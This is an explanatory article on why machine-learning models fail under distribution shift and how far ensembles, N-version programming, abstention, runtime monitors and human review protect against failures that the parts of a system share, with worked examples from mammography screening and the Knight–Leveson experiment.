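# Ensembles, redundancy and layered safeguards for unreliable machine-learning models in critical applications

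## What is brittle performance, and which defences are used against it?

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians. Software firms build them into agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds with little or no human approval. A model can score well in tests and then do badly in use, so engineers usually add safeguards when they put one into a critical application. These include further models, rules for when the model should withhold its output, a backup controller and a human reviewer. How much these safeguards help depends largely on whether the parts of the protected system fail on the same cases.

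Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs differ, even slightly, from a model's training data. Distribution shift is the difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates four forms of it. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the task stays the same. In label shift, outcomes become rarer or more common. In concept drift, the relation between an input and its right answer changes. In adversarial shift, somebody picks inputs to cause errors. Distribution shift often has mundane causes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that arise when a hospital changes its scanner or a laboratory stains its tissue slides by a different protocol.

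### One screening programme, three machines

A breast-screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen provides a clear example. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial cancer-detection program on 22,673 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 2022 and 2023, taken on Siemens, GE and Philips machines. The software carried the European CE mark and was licensed for all three makes. An executive at iCAD, its maker, said the firm had trained it on about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

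The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. In their simulation the researchers flagged every examination that scored 23 or more, because that cutoff gave the best combination of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free examinations left unflagged) over the whole dataset. The results by machine were these:

| Machine | Median score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Screen-detected cancers missed |
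|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 76.9% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 95.4% | 12 of 33 |

The sensitivity figure for Philips is based on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 81%. The evidence for the shift in scores is stronger. Philips images scored about 10 points lower than the rest after adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women. A separate cutoff of 16 for the Philips machine raised sensitivity there to 77.1%, so a misplaced threshold explains only part of the loss. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software's training data included too few Philips images, but they also name image processing and image quality as possible causes.

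A shift can also push scores the other way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, without influencing anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold on data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked images as well as before, with an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, of 0.98, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A newer model of Hologic mammography machine probably contributed, since in the researchers' older data the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged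 on it and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

None of these changes would seem large to a layperson, and even smaller ones can lower the performance of language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports losses of up to about 21% on standard tests when questions are reworded but keep their meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models with release dates up to mid-2026. Most of the agents coped well when a software tool failed or returned an error, but many had trouble with paraphrased instructions.

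*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats such failures as a mistake in the specification: the developers did not properly define the conditions under which the model has to work. Makers of airborne software already treat a lack of robustness this way. On that view, the remedy would be to add the Philips machine to the requirements and test the model on it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* gives a deeper cause, which is that such a model cannot adapt itself and has to wait for people to do it. Both explanations can be true. A better specification covers only the machines that somebody thought to list, so the defences below are mainly for the others.

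### Misses, false alarms and calibration

A miss, or false negative, is a case that the model should have flagged but did not. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that it flagged but should not have. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and when the condition is rare, false alarms accumulate quickly. On the Siemens machine, the Swiss cutoff flagged roughly 2,770 examinations, of which 67 involved cancer. Averages are also misleading here, since sensitivity was 83.8% across all three machines but only 65.7% on one of them.

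A poor model can miss many real cases and also raise many false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff in hundreds of US hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an external test of the early version at one academic centre, where the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays, but performance differed widely between institutions and the model raised many false alarms.

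Many models also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is the match between that stated confidence and how often the model is right: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n* in its bin:

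calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Well-calibrated confidence is not always useful. A model that is right nine times in ten and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination had not improved on one of their two sets of tasks.

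Both properties matter because people act on confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that people may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives them the chance to step in. A distribution shift can make this signal unreliable without any visible sign. The median score of the screen-detected cancers was 75 on Siemens images and 28 on Philips images, so a radiologist used to the Siemens scores would have found the Philips scores falsely reassuring.

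### Four kinds of failure

Random errors follow no pattern that a developer could name. Two networks that differ only in their random starting points will disagree on some borderline images. Agents vary even between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with random sampling switched off wherever the model allowed it, and the same agent often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

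A systematic error recurs on a whole type of input, as the low scores did on Philips images. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classes software failures in general as systematic. A programming flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return, while hardware parts break down at random, at rates that engineers can measure. The paper concludes that hardware-safety techniques do not carry over to machine learning. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, disagree and adapt one of those techniques, which lists failure modes with their causes and effects. They do not adopt the assumption that failures are random, so the dispute is narrower than it looks.

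Hardware and sensor faults can also degrade a model's performance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults in a vehicle's outward-looking sensors by root cause, which can be hardware failure, the environment, poor calibration or software. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers parts that work as designed but not well enough for the conditions, such as a radar with dirt on its cover. Some faults involve both, as when a cracked lens lets moisture condense inside. The origin of the fault makes little difference to the downstream model, because a damaged sensor produces unfamiliar data, which is a form of distribution shift.

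A deliberate attack differs from all of these in that a person chooses the case on which the model fails. An error's frequency in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker can cause it.

Averaging several models works well against random errors and poorly against systematic ones, and a little algebra shows why. Write each model's error on a case as *b* + *v*, where *b* is the part that all the models share and *v* is a part that differs from model to model, with mean zero and variance σ². If the *v* parts are uncorrelated, the average of *M* models has an expected squared error of

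*b*² + σ²/*M*

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose that 25 models each score Philips images 10 points too low, give or take a random 5 points. Their average will be 10 points too low, give or take 1. It is steadier, and perhaps more convincing, but just as biased. Averaging also doesn't remove noise in the image itself, because every model receives the same blurred picture. Errors from a broken camera that feeds all 25 models, or from a doctored image that fools all of them, belong in the *b* term too.

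### Accuracy, reliability and availability

Accuracy is the share of right answers on some set of cases. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at one task. If two agents are both 50% accurate, one that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds on every task half the time scores 0. Repeated attempts can help the second agent but not the first, whose operator has to keep it away from the tasks it cannot do. Over 24 months of model releases,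 the researchers found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability.

The claim also has to cover the whole system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong even though no single component of the system appears to have failed.

Giving no answer can count as a failure or a success, depending on what the system is specified to do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service and availability as readiness for correct service, and it counts a failure to deliver any service as an outage. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the case to a person. If the system's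 job is to give a correct answer or else refer the case, a referral is correct service, and the system can be reliable without being available as a source of answers. The drawback is that some people get no result from the system, as happened to women in the Swiss study. Blum and colleagues had to leave out all 4,256 examinations from one site, whose machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and the software could not process another 485. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a screening service which replaces its second reader with software must still be able to call on a human one.

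### The defences

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction by averaging or voting. In a deep ensemble, the members are neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The designer assumes that the members make different errors, so that when one is wrong, most of the others are right. Disagreement between them can then also serve as a warning. But if the training data includes no examples from a particular machine, no member has learned from that machine, and they may all be wrong together.

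Builders of an N-version system try to create the differences on purpose. N separately developed versions do the same task, and the system compares their outputs or takes a vote. The versions may come from different teams or use different algorithms, data or sensors. Builders hope the versions will fail independently, meaning that knowing one version failed tells you nothing about whether another did. Only then may an engineer multiply the failure probabilities together, which is the calculation that predicts large gains from voting. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying without evidence of independence. The threat to independence is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that hits several parts at once.

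An alternative to adding models is selective prediction, in which a single model declines to answer, typically when its confidence falls below a set level. This lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. The method works only if the model has low confidence in the cases it would get wrong, because abstaining does not catch confident mistakes.

Backup controllers are used in machines that move. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and can trigger a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person. In a simplex architecture, the monitor passes control from a capable but unverified controller to a simple verified one. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time and the simple controller works in the situation that the capable one could not handle. Detection is the harder part when the monitor inspects only inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring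 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that some failures arise from faults that do not show in the input. Stopping can also cause harm, as it has when robotaxis halted in traffic.

Human review puts a person between the model's output and its consequences, and NIST suggests it where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. The reviewer is supposed to fail on different cases from the model, which requires judging each case independently. In breast screening, two people read each mammogram in many countries, and the second may work blinded, without knowing the first reader's decision, or unblinded. A reviewer who sees the model's output first is like an unblinded second reader and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

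Defence in depth stacks several of these measures, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails. An agent that handles payments might have a filter on incoming text, a model trained to refuse improper requests, a separate program that checks each transaction against a list of permissions, and a clerk who approves large transactions. Each layer can be unreliable on its own, provided that the layers miss different cases. Designers can try to achieve this for accidental failures by using different kinds of layers, but an attacker can try many inputs to find one that gets past them all.

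## How much should redundancy help, and what do shared failures cost?

Suppose that three models each give a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of cases, and that the system succeeds when at least two of them are right. If the models fail independently, the chance that one particular pair is wrong while the third model is right is *p*²(1 − *p*). There are three such pairs, and all three models are wrong together with probability *p*³. The failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote is therefore

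3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 0.05 this comes to 0.00725, about a seventh of a single model's failure rate. A majority vote among five such models would have a failure rate of 0.00116. The gain is larger for better models. Three that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail as a group about three times in a million. The gain disappears at *p* = 0.5, and above that voting raises the failure rate, because most of the voters are usually wrong.

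### Hard cases

Voting can lose its benefit if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on half of those, and that no version ever fails on the rest. The failure rate *p* of one version is still 0.05. The vote fails on a hard input with probability 3(0.5)² − 2(0.5)³ = 0.5, so it also fails on 5% of all inputs, which is no better than one version. If instead one twelfth of inputs are hard and each version fails on 60% of those, the vote fails on 64.8% of them, and its overall failure rate rises to 0.054. The table compares these cases with a milder one, in which a quarter of inputs are hard and each version fails on a fifth of those.

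| Hard inputs | Failure rate on hard inputs | One version | Two versions both fail | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (equal difficulty) | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00725 | 0 |
| One in 4 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0 |
| One in 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One in 12 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

A test that measured only the accuracy of the individual versions could not tell these four systems apart.

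Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general case. They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If a developer draws two programs from this population independently, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure rate:

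P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

Here *p* is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of an average program, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. In the third row of the table the variance is 0.0225, which accounts for nine-tenths of the joint failures. Because a variance cannot be negative, programs that separate teams write in the same way will on average fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins, each of which lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

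The versions in this model never influence one another. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that the versions' failures are still dependent because when one fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. In their worked example, a typical version fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%. Once one version has failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

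Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy when the target is very high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only a tenth of programs fail on the hardest ones. Voting among five versions then cuts the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs and chose these difficulties as plausible guesses. More generally, they found that extra versions cannot remove failures on inputs where more than half the population of programs fails. If no such inputs exist, voting does at least as well, on average, as a single version.

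The same reasoning applies to a deep ensemble if we define the population as all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starts. Images from an unfamiliar scanner, such as the Philips machine in St. Gallen, would then be highly difficult for the whole population.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Advocates of N-version programming hoped for large gains. Some argued that voting would let developers accept less reliable versions, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind these hopes. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote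 a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

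The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But they failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 126. The observed number was 100.5 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Programs from different universities also failed together, so habits shared by students at one university don't explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. By chance, the two would have shared about 0.3 failures.

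The number of mistakes that programs share is a poor guide to how often they fail together. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the students' programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. Several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Another shared mistake rarely made programs fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs.

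Voting still helped considerably. The students' programs failed on an average of 0.0007 of inputs, and three-version votes on an average of 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 0.000001, so the improvement was more than thirty times smaller than it would have been with independent failures. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

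The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avižienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working on a class project, that the specification was only six pages long, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and his colleagues had run their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

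Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first paper. Their critics had also used students. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The six-language study had counted identical faults but, as far as they could find, had not tested whether programs failed on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults whose failures correlated with those caused by the faults of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

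Later evidence favours Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. A NASA team that included one of their critics tested 20 more programs and reached the same conclusion, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same pattern in code written by language models. But the critics' objections about process have some support. Bishop compares the main experiments up to the mid-1990s in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, and reports that the average three-version vote in the NASA experiment reduced failures only fourfold compared with a single version. The reduction was about thirteenfold in a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules for communication and much more testing. Its versions had fewer faults overall and only two shared faults, each found in two of the 12 programs.

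Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They said that a reliability estimate may be far too optimistic if it assumes that versions fail independently, but they did not say that N-version programming never works.

### Where shared failures come from

Many shared faults in these experiments began in the specification. Bishop cites a German experiment with reactor software in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. Testing had removed most of the individual programmers' mistakes but left many of the faults caused by the specification. Wrong labels can cause shared faults in machine learning in the same way. If a hospital's records give the wrong diagnosis for some type of case, every model trained on them learns the error, and a test set drawn from the same records will not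 reveal it.

Failures can also coincide when the underlying errors are unrelated. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it computes one condition wrongly, the output changes only when all the other conditions are false. A second version receives the same input, so its mistakes affect the output in the same cases. Bishop shows that if the other conditions are all false on a fraction *P* of inputs, even independent internal errors coincide at the output about 1/*P* times as often as they would if the output failures were independent. When *P* = 0.1, they coincide about ten times as often. The missile problem contains many conditions of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it may have been close to a worst case for this effect.

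### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If developers build one version by method A and another by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

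A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example, a tenth of inputs are hard for each method, and each version fails on a random half of its method's hard inputs. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the two versions fail together on 2.5% of all inputs. If only 1% of all inputs are hard for both, they fail together on 0.25%, the same rate as under independence. If no inputs are hard for both, they never fail together.

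This is the strongest theoretical argument for combining unlike components, such as a camera and a radar, instead of using several cameras. The benefit depends on the methods having different hard cases, which a difference in design does not guarantee. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods among versions for certain systems that need only one version to work. For two-out-of-three votes, they found no simple rule that avoids conditions nobody can check in practice.

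Negative dependence can occur. Bishop describes a follow-up to a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written software for a nuclear reactor's protection system. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs coincided far more often than they would by chance, and others far less often. In the pairs with the strongest negative dependence, one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so both programs could not be wrong at the same time.

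### Putting a number on dependence

Hardware engineers usually summarise shared failures with a single number, the beta factor. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes, such as vibration, contamination or poor maintenance. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model for such failures, because the safety standard IEC 61508 covers it.

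If a system needs only one of its two cameras, and each fails on 1% of demands, independent failures would disable both on 0.01% of demands. But if β is 10%, perhaps because the cameras share a power supply and collect the same dirt, common causes disable both on 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of demands. Each camera's remaining failures, on 0.9% of demands, coincide on 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of demands. The system therefore fails on about 0.108% of demands, nearly eleven times the rate for independent cameras. A third camera with the same weaknesses would lower this only to about 0.100%. Halving β to 5%, for instance by giving each camera its own power supply, would lower it to 0.059% with only two cameras.

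For components that rarely fail, β is roughly the chance that a second component fails when the first one has. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, when one program failed, another program picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, which corresponds to a β of around 2%. Even this small β was enough to remove most of the gain that independence would have brought. The beta model is cruder than Eckhardt and Lee's, however, because in it a common cause disables either all the components or none of them. In the experiment, two or three programs failed together much more often than seven or eight did.

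The effective number of voters is another summary, better suited to averages. If *N* models make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. Independent models would achieve the same variance with a smaller number:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Fifteen voters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent voters. Adding a thousand more would not raise this above 2, since the limit is 1/ρ.

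In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to teams of copies of one language model. They show that when the copies answer separately, ρ equals the variance of question difficulty divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is Eckhardt and Lee's variance rescaled. Across 13 fairly small open-weight models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, and 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters. Increasing the number of copies from two to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by about one percentage point or less on most tests. Most of the models had to answer before giving any reasoning, and the two that reasoned first gained more from voting. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute such agreement on wrong answers partly to shared training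 data.

The effective number measures how steady an average is, not how often a majority is right. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the inputs are hard, ρ is 0.47 and three versions count as about 1.5 voters, but the vote is no better than a single version. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw something similar when they increased the randomness of one model's answers. The correlation fell, but the vote became no more accurate, because the additional answers were spread over different wrong options.

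### Misses against false alarms

The rule for combining detectors determines whether misses or false alarms become rarer. Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of real cases and raise a false alarm on 5% of the others, and that their errors are independent within each group. If either detector can raise the alarm, the system misses only the real cases that both miss, which is 0.1² = 1% of them. But a false alarm from either is then enough, so the system raises false alarms on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the other cases. If both detectors must agree, the system misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of real cases and raises false alarms on 0.05² = 0.25% of the others.

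The last two columns below apply these rates to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
| Either of two | 1% | 9.75% | 1 | 965 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.25% | 19 | 25 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.725% | 3 | 72 |

Acting on an alarm from either detector catches nine more cases but adds 470 false alarms. Adding a third detector can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but only if the detectors are as independent as the table assumes.

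Misses and false alarms need not be equally dependent. Suppose that half of each detector's misses are tumours too faint for any detector of this type, while false alarms come from random specks that affect each detector separately. The either-alarm rule then misses 5.3% of cases instead of 1%, but its false-alarm rate is still 9.75%. The second detector therefore adds as many unnecessary follow-up tests as expected, but achieves only about half of the expected reduction in missed cases. To decide whether a second detector is worthwhile, a developer should measure how often the two miss the same real cases, separately from how often they agree overall.

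The choice of rule also depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. The pair is dangerous only when both programs are wrong, which has probability *p*² if they fail independently. A vote of three is wrong about 3*p*² of the time, and Bishop accordingly puts the risk from a fail-safe pair at as little as a third of the risk from a voting triple. At *p* = 0.05, however, the two programs would disagree on 9.5% of inputs and stop the trains each time. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the Airbus design that Bishop describes uses pairs of computers in which one monitors the other. A pair that disagrees by more than a set amount shuts down, and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

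## Do ensembles of similar networks stay reliable on unfamiliar data?

A deep ensemble is the simplest kind of redundancy in machine learning, because the developer only has to run the same training program several times. Its members have even more in common than the students' programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment, since they share a design and a training set, including its wrong labels. On unfamiliar images, an ensemble is usually less overconfident and slightly more accurate than a single network, but its accuracy falls nearly as much as the single network's does.

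### Building a deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the standard method. The developer trains several copies of the network, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the data. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and many sets of weights fit the data well, so copies that start with different weights also end with different weights. In use, every copy processes the same input, and the ensemble outputs the average of their probabilities.

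Many older ensembles trained each member on its own random sample of the data, which typically contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. They trained every member on the full dataset instead, so their networks differ only by chance.

Suppose that three networks estimate the probability of cancer on a mammogram at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average is 0.6, the same as if all three had estimated 0.6. One measure of a prediction's uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of cancer and no cancer, which is 0.48 for the average in both cases. This uncertainty is the sum of the members' average uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Disagreement contributes 0.25 of the 0.48 in the first case and nothing when all three networks give 0.6. Developers usually read a large spread as a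 sign that the training data did not determine the answer, and a system can abstain when the spread is large.

### What averaging guarantees

Log loss, a common measure of error for probabilities, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Its curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never runs below the curve. Jensen's inequality, a general result about convex functions, then gives for *M* networks

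−ln((1/*M*) Σ *p*<sub>m</sub>) ≤ (1/*M*) Σ (−ln *p*<sub>m</sub>)

The left side is the ensemble's log loss and the right side is the average log loss of its members. The two are equal only if every member assigns the same probability to the right answer. If the mammogram above does show cancer, the three networks have losses of 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 0.88, while the ensemble's loss is 0.51. If it does not, the members' losses average 1.34 and the ensemble's loss is 0.92.

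The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, not with its best, which had a loss of only 0.11 in the cancer case. It also does not cover accuracy. If three networks choose between two answers and assign the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong.

For squared error there is an exact formula. Let *f*<sub>m</sub> be one member's prediction, *f̄* the average prediction and *y* the true value. Each member's error is the sum of its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

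*f*<sub>m</sub> − *y* = (*f*<sub>m</sub> − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(*f̄* − *y*)² = (1/*M*) Σ (*f*<sub>m</sub> − *y*)² − (1/*M*) Σ (*f*<sub>m</sub> − *f̄*)²

The ensemble's error is therefore the average error of its members minus their disagreement. If three networks predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for an image of a real cancer, the ensemble's error is 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16, so averaging removes almost half of the error. If the image instead comes from an unfamiliar scanner and the networks predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average member error is 0.647 and the disagreement is only 0.007, so averaging removes about 1% of the error. An ensemble can help on unfamiliar data only as much as its members disagree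 there, and disagreement gained by making individual members worse brings no benefit.

### The early evidence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that their ensembles estimated uncertainty at least as well as more complicated methods, and made less confident predictions on kinds of input absent from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a larger comparison by researchers at Google, then made deep ensembles a standard choice. It tested ensembles of ten networks against a single network and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. The image tests used photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths.

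Ensembles had the highest accuracy on the distorted photographs and the lowest calibration error when the distortion was strong. Five networks gave most of the gain, although adding more, up to 50, still helped. A popular alternative, temperature scaling, adjusts a network's confidence after training to match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary images but much less well as the distortion grew, and on the shifted advertising data it gave worse probabilities than no adjustment at all.

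A Bayesian method, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, did better than the ensembles on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. On the advertising data, another method overtook the ensembles once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categories. More importantly, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift increased. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a short summary of the same work, described the models as "becoming confidently wrong", but still recommended ensembles as the most robust option they had tested.

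### Could one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the intuitive explanation for this robustness and found little support for it. According to that explanation, the training data constrains all the members, so they agree on familiar inputs. Far from that data, nothing makes them agree, and their disagreement should both cancel errors and serve as a warning to the user.

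The members of their ensembles did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less confident on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally confident, the difference in disagreement shrank to a few percentage points at most. Disagreement between members therefore provided largely the same information as their individual confidence.

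They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error summed over all possible answers) of about 0.084 on the ordinary test images and about 0.210 on a second test set of new photographs, which other researchers had collected by the original procedure. The two approaches also helped on mostly the same images. The ensemble's improvement over a single small network had a correlation with the wider network's improvement of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new photographs.

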